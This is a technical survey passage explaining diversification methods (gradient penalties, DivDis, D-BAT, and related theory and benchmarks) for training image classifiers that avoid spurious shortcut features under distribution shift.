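In 2021, Teney and colleagues proposed training a set of classifiers together on the same images and labels, with a penalty for similarity between them. To save computation, the classifiers can share a feature extractor f, usually a pretrained network, which turns image k into a list of numbers hₖ. Each classifier gᵢ is a small network that takes hₖ as input and has its own random initial weights.

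The penalty uses input gradients. A classifier's input gradient at an image is a list with one number per input value, giving how fast the top score changes as that value increases. If the score depends heavily on the grass, the gradient is large in the grassy part of the picture. To compare two classifiers, the method takes the dot product of their gradients, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large and positive when both respond strongly to the same inputs in the same way. The shared loss is

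Σᵢ R(gᵢ ∘ f) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

where R is the ordinary training loss, so the first sum is ERM for every classifier. The second sum covers all pairs of classifiers and all training images, and λ sets its weight.

A first-order Taylor expansion shows why this should change predictions on unfamiliar data. Near a training point h₀, each classifier's score is approximately

gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇gᵢ(h₀)

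Since all the classifiers fit the same label at h₀, the first term is about the same for each. Subtracting one classifier's score from another's leaves

g₁(h) − g₂(h) ≈ (h − h₀) · (∇g₁(h₀) − ∇g₂(h₀))

The gap between the scores grows with the new input's distance from the training point, unless the gradients are identical, in which case the gap is always zero.

For example, describe each picture by two numbers, one for the animal (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and one for the background (1 for grass, −1 for sand). A cow on grass is (1, 1). An animal classifier with gradient (1, 0) and a background classifier with gradient (0, 1) both give it a score of 1, meaning "cow". Replacing the grass with sand changes the input by (0, −2). The animal classifier's score stays at 1, while the background classifier's falls to −1, meaning "camel". If both classifiers had used the background, both scores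 would have fallen to −1.

This argument is incomplete because a linear approximation is reliable only close to a training point, and a photograph from a new country may not be close to any. How much the two scores differ also depends on the direction of the shift, since a change perpendicular to both gradients affects neither score. The penalty therefore makes it possible for the models to disagree on shifted images but doesn't guarantee that they will.

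The gradient penalty also doesn't directly favour complex features. Teney and colleagues reason that if ordinary training finds the simplest solution, any varied set of models must include more complex ones. Whether those generalise better depends on the task, and someone still has to choose among them.

Comparing weights would not show whether two models compute different things, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing what it computes. Training the models one at a time, each made to differ from those before it, worked poorly on the collages because each new model used another pixel of the digit. Training all of them at once, with a penalty on every pair, let some of them settle on other tiles.

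The classifiers can lower the dot product just by making all their gradients smaller. Teney and colleagues compared their method with penalties on gradient size alone, which brought some but not all of the benefit on real images. The choice of λ is a more serious limitation. For their experiments on photographs of human activities, they selected λ on the OOD test set and reported finding no reliable way to set it otherwise. Tuning in those experiments therefore required OOD labels, although training did not.

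### From dot products to independence

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues justify the penalty more rigorously, using a definition from earlier work by Andrew Ross and colleagues. Two models are locally independent at an input x if their outputs are statistically independent when small Gaussian noise is added to x. Knowing how the noise changed one model's output would then reveal nothing about how it changed the other's.

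Let the noise ε have standard deviation s in every direction. If s is small, each output is approximately

fᵢ(x + ε) ≈ fᵢ(x) + ε · ∇fᵢ(x)

Each output is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the same Gaussian noise, so the two outputs are jointly Gaussian. Their variances are s²|∇f₁|² and s²|∇f₂|², and their covariance is s² ∇f₁ · ∇f₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

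ρ = (∇f₁ · ∇f₂) / (|∇f₁| |∇f₂|) = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. The noise level s cancels out. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and for two jointly Gaussian variables it is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). So for the two models it is

MI = −½ ln(1 − cos² θ)

This is zero exactly when the gradients are perpendicular, and it grows without limit as they align. Teney and colleagues penalise cos² θ, which is also smallest when the gradients are perpendicular but never exceeds 1. The table compares it with the dot product for pairs of two-dimensional gradients. Mutual information is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

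| Gradients | Dot product | cos² θ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | infinite |

For the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), the dot product is 1 and the lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine is 1/√2 and its square is 0.5. The mutual information is −½ ln 0.5, or about 0.35 nats. Making both gradients ten times smaller cuts the dot product a hundredfold but leaves the squared cosine unchanged, so models can't lower this penalty just by shrinking their gradients. Opposite gradients also get the full penalty, since both models then respond to the same feature. A penalty on the dot product would be lower for opposite gradients than for perpendicular ones.

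The better-founded penalty does not always work better. Cosine versions gave no improvement in the 2021 experiments. When Teney and colleagues repeated the 2022 collage experiments on features from a pretrained network, the plain dot product worked better, and they write that they don't know why.

### Single pixels and the data manifold

Models can satisfy either penalty by using different pixels of the same feature. The shrunken collages in the 2022 experiments have 16 × 16 pixels, of which the digit takes up 8 × 8. In principle, 64 models could each classify by a different pixel of the digit and still have perpendicular gradients. The trained models did something similar. With the independence penalty alone, it took far more than 32 models before any used features outside the digit, and plots of the gradients showed each model relying on one or a few pixels.

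These differences are meaningless because neighbouring pixels in real images tend to change together. Suppose two pixels of a digit are always equal. A model with gradient (1, 0) uses one pixel and a model with gradient (0, 1) uses the other. The squared cosine between the gradients is 0, but the models agree on every real image because the two pixels always have the same value.

The remedy is to keep the gradients on the data manifold of natural images. Teney and colleagues project each gradient onto the manifold, which means keeping only the part that points in directions in which real images vary. They then penalise the squared distance between the gradient and its projection:

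L = |proj(∇f) − ∇f|²

In the two-pixel example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both project to (0.5, 0.5), so each has a penalty of 0.5. Only gradients along the diagonal have no penalty, and any two of those have a squared cosine of 1, so the two pixels support only one independent model. More generally, the number of independent models can't exceed the number of dimensions of the manifold. Teney and colleagues estimated this at about 24 for the collages, and results did get worse with more than 24 models.

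The projection has to be learned from unlabelled images, and there are two ways to do this. The simpler is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which the images vary most. On the collages, 24 such directions captured about 85% of the variance. The other is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers (24 here) and reconstructs the image from them, and which can represent a curved manifold. To project a gradient, the method passes it through the autoencoder as if it were a tiny change to the image. The reconstruction preserves changes typical of real images but mostly removes changes to isolated pixels.

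With both penalties, as few as four models covered all four tiles of the collages. The models' gradients formed coherent regions of the image, even though the networks were fully connected and had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The VAE did better than PCA on this dataset. Comparing only projections of the gradients, as Ross's group had done, failed with these networks because the loss became too hard to optimise, but it later worked with linear classifiers on tissue slides.

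The constraint depends on which combinations of features appear in the unlabelled images. For the collages, Teney and colleagues built the manifold from the training and test images together, without labels, so it covered every combination of tiles. If all the unlabelled pictures in the two-number cow example showed cows on grass or camels on sand, they would be the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on the same diagonal as the two pixels. The constraint would then merge animal and background just as it merged the pixels, and would penalise the animal rule. The effect would be less complete with real photographs, which also vary within each class. But to separate meaningful differences from meaningless ones, the constraint still needs unlabelled data in which the features don't always occur together, so someone has to collect pictures of cows on sand.

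### From many models back to one

The penalties make each model somewhat less accurate, because it has to fit the labels while staying different from the others. The 2022 method therefore ends with an optional round of fine-tuning without either penalty. To stop the models drifting back to the same feature, each one trains on its own masked copy of the data. For every image, the method compares the models' gradients at each pixel, leaves the pixel visible only to the model with the largest gradient, and replaces it for the other models with a value from a random image in the same batch. If one model relies on the digit and another on the vehicle, each then trains on images in which the other's tile is mostly noise.

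The last step, which Teney and colleagues call distillation, combines the features of several models in one. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another, but here the new model learns from the labels. They take the two models that do best on an OOD validation set and merge their masks, so that a pixel is visible if either model used it. They then train a new model from scratch on the masked images, and repeat the process as long as validation accuracy rises, usually two or three times. Averaging the predictions of every model in an ensemble, good and bad, failed completely on the collages. Distillation keeps only the chosen features, but it needs labelled OOD data to choose them.

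Training requires modest computation when the classifiers are small. In the 2021 experiments, up to 96 of them trained in parallel on a laptop because they shared batches of data and the compute-heavy feature extractor. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of classifiers. The main extra computation is in second derivatives, because SGD has to compute how the input gradients change with the weights. A linear classifier avoids this step because its input gradient is just its list of weights.

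The method is harder to apply to large networks because the feature extractor has to stay frozen. If the independence penalty could alter the extractor, it could end up copying the same feature into several channels, with each classifier using a different copy. The gradients would then be perpendicular even though the models used the same feature. With a frozen extractor, the method can recover only features that the pretrained network already extracts. On Camelyon17, the final classifiers' performance depended heavily on the choice of pretrained network. Training a complete copy of a large network for each model would avoid this limit but take much more compute.

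### Adapting to new images without labels

Later work applies gradient penalties to test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps updating as unlabelled test images arrive. A common objective is to minimise the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p over the classes, where p is the probability the model gives each class. A 50–50 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99–1 prediction has 0.06. Minimising entropy makes the model more confident, but confident predictions can be wrong, so this objective constrains what the model learns even less than ERM does.

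Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, measured how much accuracy varies between runs that reach similar entropy. They ran DeYO, an existing entropy-based method, on zoom-blurred ImageNet pictures, one image at a time, and changed only the random seed. Five runs ended with entropy of 0.245 ± 0.003, but their accuracies were 32.9%, 34.6%, 37.5%, 41.8% and 45.1%. The small differences in entropy could not have identified the best run, since the run with the lowest entropy scored 34.6% and the run with the highest scored 32.9%.

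The remedy is to adapt three copies of the model together and average their predictions. The copies share all their weights except those of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Each copy lowers the entropy of its own predictions, and a penalty discourages alignment between the copies' input gradients. These are gradients of the entropy because there are no labels from which to compute a classification loss. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward alignment, but the text makes clear that the penalty should discourage it.) Of three ways to compare gradients, the dot product again did better than the cosine for most penalty weights.

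Three copies with no penalty already form an ensemble, so the fair test of the gradient penalty is how much it improves on that ensemble. The table shows accuracy on severely corrupted ImageNet images for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). SAR is another single-model method.

| Test | SAR | DeYO | Three copies, no penalty | Three copies, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time, ViT | 55.31% | 60.57% | 62.17% | 63.14% |
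| Shifting class frequencies, ResNet-50 | 35.89% | 41.65% | 41.74% | 43.27% |
| Shifting class frequencies, ViT | 55.98% | 62.37% | 62.84% | 63.36% |
| Mixed corruptions, ResNet-50 | 38.12% | 31.36% | 33.06% | 34.36% |
| Mixed corruptions, ViT | 57.78% | 57.05% | 60.56% | 61.36% |

The penalty gives a consistent but small gain of 0.5 to 1.5 points over the plain ensemble, and on mixed corruptions with ResNet-50 the single-model SAR beats every version. The benefit is larger where DeYO was unstable. On zoom blur, DeYO averaged 38.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. Three copies without a penalty averaged 47.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and adding the gradient penalty raised the average to 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. SAR reached 50.6% on the same images with a single copy. Most of the improvement over DeYO in both accuracy and stability came from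 having three copies.

Averaging removes the need to pick a model, a step that requires OOD labels in the earlier gradient methods. It suits corruptions like these, where the copies make partly different mistakes. It would help less with the cow problem, where two background classifiers would outweigh one animal classifier. It also roughly triples the computation for each prediction, and Shamsi and colleagues found little further gain from more than three copies.

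With one image at a time and the vision transformer, a penalty that directly pushes the copies' predictions apart did slightly better overall than the gradient penalty, at 63.36%, and clearly better on zoom blur, at 54.8%.

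## How does disagreement on unlabelled data separate features, and when does it pick the wrong one?

The gradient penalties of Teney and colleagues compare how models respond to small changes in an input. Two methods from early 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, instead compare the models' answers on unlabelled images in which the features don't always occur together. If two classifiers agree on every labelled image but give different answers for an unlabelled image of a cow on sand, they have learned different rules. DivDis and D-BAT reward different kinds of disagreement, so they work best with different unlabelled data.

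### DivDis: statistically independent answers

Lee and colleagues' DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate") compares the models in its ε-optimal set by their answers on an unlabelled target dataset. Two models count as the same if they give the same answer for every image in that dataset, so the choice of unlabelled data determines which differences between models count. If the target images show only cows on grass and camels on sand, a model that uses the animal and a model that uses the background count as the same.

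DivDis trains a single network with a shared body and several heads. The body turns an image into features, and each head is a final layer that turns those features into a probability for each class. Every training step uses one batch of labelled images and one batch of unlabelled ones, and adjusts all the weights to lower

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

CE(fᵢ) is head i's cross-entropy on the labelled batch, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the head assigns to the correct label. This term trains every head to fit the training data.

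MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between the answers of two heads across the unlabelled batch:

MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often head i answers a while head j answers b, and pᵢ(a) and pⱼ(b) are how often each head gives that answer overall. In practice, these are averages of the heads' probabilities. The sum is over all pairs of answers and is zero when the two heads' answers are independent.

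A head could also reach zero mutual information by predicting "cow" for every unlabelled image, since a constant prediction carries no information about the other head's predictions. The KL term discourages this by penalising a head when its overall mix of predictions differs from an expected mix p(y), which Lee and colleagues usually take from the training labels. If half the training images are cows, a head that always predicts "cow" on the unlabelled images has a KL term of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Taking p(y) from the training labels could do harm if cows are much rarer in the target data, but Lee and colleagues found that results on one bird dataset weren't very sensitive to the choice of p(y).

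The gradient methods had to freeze the feature extractor to stop it from copying one feature into several channels. Copying doesn't help in DivDis, because heads that use copies of the same feature still give the same answers, so the extractor can keep learning. A DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, mostly because the network processes two batches.

Lee and colleagues first tried DivDis on points in a square. The labelled points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, so either a vertical or a horizontal boundary separates the classes. The vertical one is correct. The unlabelled points cover all four quadrants. Two heads learned similar boundaries for about the first hundred steps, then diverged, one towards the vertical boundary and the other towards the horizontal one. The heads split the same way when noise made the vertical boundary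 slightly less accurate on the training data than the horizontal one. With 20 heads, the boundaries covered the whole range of straight lines that fit the labels.

### D-BAT: opposite answers

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, start from a worst-case argument. Suppose we have trained a model h₁ by ERM and want to know how badly it might do on new data whose labels we lack. If some model fits both the training data and the new data perfectly, that ideal model is one of the many that fit the training data. The error of h₁ on the new data therefore can't exceed its largest disagreement there with any model that fits the training data:

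error(h₁) ≤ max disagreement(h₁, h₂), over all h₂ that fit the training data

D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training) looks for the h₂ that reaches this maximum. It trains h₁ in the ordinary way, freezes it, and then trains h₂ to minimise its training loss plus α times the average of an agreement penalty over the unlabelled images. With two classes, the penalty for an image is

A = −log [p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow)]

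where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both models give "cow" 90%, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If one gives "cow" 90% and the other gives "camel" 90%, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. With more than two classes, the method takes one model's top class and lumps all the others together.

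Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found it unstable and prone to losing the simplest solution. They want to keep that solution because nobody knows in advance whether the simple feature is the spurious one. Sequential training keeps it as h₁, but requires a complete network for every model, whereas DivDis adds only a head.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that the method finds a different feature. Two yes-or-no features, such as colour and shape, both match the label on every training example, and h₁ uses only colour. The unlabelled data contain only the two combinations missing from training, in equal numbers. To disagree with h₁ on both combinations, h₂ has to use shape. The proof depends on these new combinations, which they call counterfactual correlations.

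The unlabelled images don't have to come from the test distribution. In one experiment, the classifiers learned to recognise the digits 0 to 4, each in its own colour, and the unlabelled images showed the digits 5 to 9 in random colours.

### What happens when two models always disagree

Suppose the unlabelled data are balanced between the two classes, and two heads predict opposite classes for every image. They predict "cow, camel" for half the images and "camel, cow" for the other half. If their predictions were independent, each of the four combinations would occur a quarter of the time. The mutual information is therefore 2 × ½ × log(½ ÷ ¼) = log 2, or 0.69 nats, the highest possible value with two classes. Two heads that always agree have the same mutual information, because in both cases one head's prediction determines the other's. So DivDis gives the opposite pair its largest penalty,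 while D-BAT gives it the smallest.

Lee and colleagues chose mutual information for DivDis because, as they point out, a model and its "adversary", which always gives the opposite answer on the target data, rely on the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information treats two models as identical when their predictions differ as much as possible.

The table uses the cow example to show when each argument is right. It pairs the background rule with four other rules on two sets of unlabelled images. One set contains all four combinations of animal and background equally often, so its spurious ratio is 0.5. The other contains only cows on sand and camels on grass. The background rule misclassifies every image in this set, so its ratio is 0.

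| Rule paired with background | Disagreement, ratio 0.5 | Mutual information, ratio 0.5 | Disagreement, ratio 0 | Mutual information, ratio 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Strict (cow and grass) | 25% | 0.22 | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient (cow or grass) | 25% | 0.22 | 50% | 0 |
| Opposite of background | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |

At ratio 0.5, the animal rule is the only one that shares no mutual information with the background rule, so DivDis favours it. D-BAT's penalty favours the reverse of the background rule. This reversed rule labels a cow on grass as a camel and gets every training label wrong, so the training loss penalises it. The result depends on whether D-BAT's penalty or the training loss is stronger.

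At ratio 0, the animal rule fits the training labels and disagrees with the background rule on every unlabelled image, so it meets both of D-BAT's criteria. DivDis, however, now gives the animal rule its largest penalty. The strict and lenient rules have no mutual information, but only because each gives the same answer for every image in this set, so the KL term penalises them. A rule that used some irrelevant detail to split both the cows on sand and the camels on grass in half would satisfy the mutual-information and KL terms but be useless.

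### Two methods with two best ratios

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) formalised this contrast as a theorem (Proposition 1) in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They used the square from Lee's experiment, where the vertical boundary is correct and the horizontal one is spurious. They considered only straight boundaries through the centre and assumed ERM finds the horizontal one. To compare the losses on equal terms, they defined DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does.

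At ratio 0, the unlabelled points lie only in the two quadrants missing from training. D-BAT's second model then learns the correct vertical boundary. DivDis-Seq's second model must agree with the first on exactly half of these points, so it learns a diagonal boundary that cuts both quadrants in two. This boundary fits every training label but classifies only 75% of the whole square correctly.

At ratio 0.5, the points cover the whole square evenly, and DivDis-Seq finds the vertical boundary, which agrees with the horizontal one on half the square. D-BAT instead finds the horizontal boundary with its labels swapped. Between these ratios, DivDis-Seq's boundary makes an angle of π/2 − arctan((1 − 2r)/(1 − r)) with the horizontal axis, where r is the ratio. At r = 0.25, this is about 56 degrees, which gives 83% accuracy over the square.

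This result explains why the papers that introduced the two methods reached opposite conclusions, since each tested at the ratio that suits its own method. Pagliardini and colleagues found that mutual information selected the diagonal on a version of this square, but they drew the unlabelled points only from the two missing quadrants, so the ratio was 0. Lee and colleagues had drawn theirs from all four quadrants, so the ratio was 0.5.

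The proof of D-BAT's failure depends on a questionable step. It assumes the models are completely confident, so agreement on even one unlabelled point makes D-BAT's penalty infinite, but a completely confident mistake on a training point would make the cross-entropy infinite too. In practice, the outcome depends on α. If h₂ had to fit the training labels, as in Pagliardini's original argument, the vertical boundary would disagree most with the horizontal one at both ratios. The failure comes from replacing that requirement with a penalty that the disagreement term can outweigh. Benoit and colleagues did observe this failure in simulations with both linear classifiers and a small neural network, where D-BAT misclassified training points at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5.

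The theorem doesn't cover ordinary DivDis, whose heads influence each other during training. In simulations, DivDis found both the vertical and horizontal boundaries at ratio 0.5 but missed the vertical one at ratio 0.

### Does the ratio matter for real images?

Benoit and colleagues then tested the prediction on Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit above a vehicle, where the digit always matched the vehicle in training. They varied how often the two matched in the unlabelled images, trained a small image network with each method, and measured how well the best model recognised the vehicle when the digit was random.

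D-BAT did best at ratio 0, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other ratios. Some loss is unavoidable, because as the ratio approaches 1, fewer of the unlabelled images contain the unfamiliar pairings that could separate the features. At 1, no method beat chance. Neither choosing the best α for each ratio nor training more models removed the pattern. At 0.5, D-BAT was generally more accurate with a larger α, although a smaller one might have been expected to help.

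The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour and gender was the shortcut. D-BAT scored 84.6% at ratio 0 and 82.8% at 0.5, and DivDis-Seq scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Each method again did best at its predicted ratio, but by less than two points, and DivDis-Seq was about as good as D-BAT even at ratio 0. At ratio 1, where disagreement can't separate gender from hair colour, both methods still scored 73–75%. The networks had probably learned something about hair colour without disagreement, so adding it helped less.

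Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable one. Estimating the ratio takes some labels. If the first model has learned the shortcut, the ratio is that model's accuracy on the unlabelled data, and labelling 50 randomly chosen examples would estimate it with a standard error of about seven percentage points when it is near 0.5. Collecting data with a ratio of 0 is harder, because someone has to leave out every cow on grass and every camel on sand, which amounts to labelling the animal in each picture. A ratio near 0.5 needs only a collection in which animal and background are unrelated.

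### Why diversity alone isn't enough

Even with suitable unlabelled data, a set of models can disagree in all the required ways without any of them being useful. A flexible enough network can fit the training labels and give any set of answers on other images. With two classes and 100 unlabelled images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, only one of which is correct.

Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues shows that a large, diverse set of models may contain none that does better than guessing. For N out-of-distribution images in two classes, there can be 2N − 1 models such that any two agree on at most half of the images, yet none is right on more than half.

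The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of 2N strings of N binary digits (where N is a power of two) in which any two strings differ in at least half their positions. Each string represents one model's answers on N images. Flipping the digits in the same positions of every string can turn one string into the true labelling without changing how many positions any two strings differ in, so every other string is wrong on at least half the images.

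With four images whose true labels are all 1, the seven other strings are 1100, 1010, 1001, 0011, 0101, 0110 and 0000. Six of these models are right on two of the four images, and the last is right on none. Benoit and colleagues extend the result to any prime number q of classes, where the accuracy is at most 1/q for suitable values of N.

The theorem shows that such sets exist, not that training is likely to find them. The disagreement loss alone is not enough to steer models towards meaningful rules, so when DivDis or D-BAT works, the learner's own bias, which comes from its architecture and pretraining, must be guiding them. Benoit and colleagues found that both methods produce models that are diverse but still fit the network's bias. The simplicity bias that leads models to rely on spurious features therefore also helps these methods work. Pagliardini and colleagues describe their goal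 as a set of hypotheses that is both diverse and simple, with the best one among the few simplest.

The same bias can also make the method fail. Suppose the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera. The second network, h₂, could fit the training labels using the background and give the opposite answer whenever it detects the new camera. It would then disagree with h₁ on every unlabelled photograph without using the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature. Large networks can find such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason the best α in the D-BAT experiments ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. The other reason is that when the unlabelled data closely resemble the training data and h₁ already does well on them, a large α forces h₂ to make mistakes.

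### Do the losses really maximise disagreement?

The number of images on which two models give different answers changes in jumps as the weights change, so researchers can't maximise it directly. They instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) asked whether minimising common surrogates also maximises the real objective, which they define as α times a model's disagreement with a reference model on the target data, minus its disagreement with a reference on the source data. In D-BAT, the target reference is h₁ and the source reference is the true labels. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if, with unlimited data and a completely flexible model, approaching its minimum also means approaching the maximum of the real objective.

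Two surrogate losses for disagreement are provably inconsistent when there are more than two classes. Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg introduced one to bound a model's error on new data, and Tom Ginsberg and colleagues introduced the other to detect harmful distribution shifts. Neither paper was about separating features.

The Ginsberg loss can leave a model agreeing with the references when it should disagree. For example, suppose an image is equally common in the source and target data, and there are five possible classes. Both references label it "cow", and disagreeing on the target counts twice as much as agreeing on the source, so the best answer is any class except "cow". The surrogate loss adds −log p(cow) for agreement to twice the average of −log p over the other four classes for disagreement. At its minimum, "cow" has probability 1/3 and each other class has 1/6. The model still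 answers "cow" because the loss is lowest when the remaining probability is split evenly among the other classes.

With five classes, this loss is inconsistent whenever the weight on agreement is between 1/4 and 1 times the weight on disagreement. For the Rosenfeld–Garg loss, which compares the score for "cow" with the average of the other scores, the range is 5/8 to 1. With two classes, both losses are consistent because there is only one other class to choose.

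The proposed remedy replaces the disagreement term with −log(1 − p(cow)), which lowers the probability of "cow" without favouring any split of the rest. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that this loss, paired with cross-entropy, is consistent for any number of classes. The example suggests that the guarantee needs an extra condition. The new loss also reaches its minimum when "cow" has a probability of 1/3. Since any split of the rest is equally good, the loss permits the even split, in which "cow" is still the top answer. Counting a model as agreeing only when it gives "cow" more than half the probability would close this gap.

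The new loss found a larger disagreement than the Rosenfeld–Garg loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset shift and model. It also did better than the Ginsberg loss at detecting a harmful shift in five-class heart-disease data from only ten target samples. The detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.908 with the new loss and 0.821 with the Ginsberg loss.

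These findings have limited consequences for DivDis and D-BAT. Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss has no consistency guarantee, but they don't prove it inconsistent, and they don't analyse DivDis's mutual information. D-BAT's penalty reduces to the proposed remedy, −log(1 − p), when h₁ is completely confident. The inconsistency arises only for images that occur in both the source and target data. In the cow problem these are the familiar pairings, such as cows on grass, where we want the models to agree. A surrogate that maximised disagreement more faithfully on these images would push D-BAT harder towards the opposite of the background rule.

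### Choosing among the heads

After training produces several heads, someone has to pick one. Lee and colleagues call this step disambiguation and offer three methods for it. The table gives the number of target labels each method needed on the digit-and-vehicle images.

| Strategy | What a person does | Target labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Active queries | Labels the images on which the heads disagree most | 1 |
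| Random queries | Labels a random sample of target images | 32 |
| Inspection | Looks at heat maps for training images | 0 |

For active queries, the method sums the differences between the heads' predictions on each unlabelled image, obtains labels for the images with the largest totals, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. One label is enough when the heads have cleanly separated the digit from the vehicle, because they make opposite predictions and only one can be correct. In most other experiments, Lee and colleagues used 16 labels.

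A few labels are much less reliable when the heads are less distinct. In the earlier example, two models score 82% and 80% and disagree on a fifth of the images. The better model is right on only 55% of the disputed images. If the images chosen for labelling are typical of these, we would pick the better model 55% of the time with a single label and about 65% of the time with 16. But a wrong choice would lower accuracy by only two points.

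Random queries waste labels on images where the heads agree, but people can do the labelling in advance, before any training. Lee and colleagues derive a number of random labels that is enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. The gap matters far more than the number of heads. With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and 99% confidence, the formula gives 48 labels. This is cautious, since seven random labels were enough to choose between the animal and background rules on the balanced cow test. With a gap of 0.1, it gives about 1,200.

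Inspection uses Grad-CAM heat maps. On one training image, both heads gave the same label, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the task is about vehicles can pick the right head from this one example. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison where a dataset already has outlines or boxes around its objects.

These strategies can help only if at least one head has learned the right feature, so Benoit and colleagues consider diversification the critical stage and use oracle selection in their experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues chose between D-BAT's two models by validation accuracy. In their synthetic tests, the validation images had random shortcuts, so this choice relied on labelled out-of-distribution data.

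## What do tests with built-in shortcuts show?

Nobody has a complete list of the features that predict the labels in a set of natural photographs, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found one that ERM missed. Researchers therefore build datasets with known shortcuts and break the link between shortcut and label in the test images.

### Four tiles, four possible rules

Teney and colleagues use collages of four small tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a house number 0 or 1 from SVHN, a pullover or a coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. In training, all four tiles always match the label, so a network could learn the task from any of them. In each of the four test sets, a different tile matches the label and the other three are random, so a model's four scores show which tiles it relies on.

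ERM scores 99.8% on the test set where the MNIST digit is the tile that matches the label, and about 50% on the other three. Its average is 62.5%, about what a perfect score on one test set and chance on the rest would give. The table gives the main results from 2022. The upper bound comes from training on data like each test set.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
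| ERM | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Dot-product gradient penalty, 128 models | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Independence and manifold penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then masked fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Full method, with feature combination | about 100% | 92.3% | 80.8% | 68.5% | 85.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

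With only eight models, the dot-product penalty averaged 64.2%, barely better than ERM. With the manifold constraint added, which discourages reliance on isolated pixels, eight models did nearly as well as 128 had without it. The biggest gain after that came from fine-tuning each model on its own masked images with the penalties switched off. This added 20 points on Fashion-MNIST, so some models had apparently located the clothing but still classified it poorly. Combining features from several models added only 0.6 points.

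The 85.4% figure is an average over different models, because Teney and colleagues use oracle selection separately for each test set. No single model scores that high. A model that classified one tile perfectly and ignored the rest could average only 62.5%, and one that classified all four perfectly and gave them equal votes would average about 69%. The result is good evidence that the method produces a usable model for every tile, but it doesn't show how to choose between those models.

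Teney and colleagues expected DivDis and D-BAT to do badly on the collages because both had trained only two models. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on them, using unlabelled collages in which the tiles varied independently. Average accuracy was about 70% with two heads and 73.5% with four. With four heads, accuracy was 99.4% on MNIST, 75.1% on SVHN, 66.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 53.4% on CIFAR-10. So DivDis can find more than two features, though it barely found the one in the CIFAR-10 tiles.

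DivDis was more accurate than the gradient penalty on larger images. Lee and colleagues' version of the 2021 gradient penalty, with 16 models, averaged 78% accuracy on the small collages. When they doubled the height and width of the collages, it fell to about chance on everything except the digit, while DivDis with four heads stayed at about 73%. A bigger digit gives the models more pixels to divide between them, and the comparison left out the manifold constraint.

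Small differences between these papers' results mean little, because results for the same method vary widely. The dot-product penalty with eight models averages 64.2% in Teney and colleagues' 2022 results, 69.2% in Lee and colleagues' reimplementation, and 73.7% in the earlier figures that Lee and colleagues quote.

### When every training image fits the shortcut

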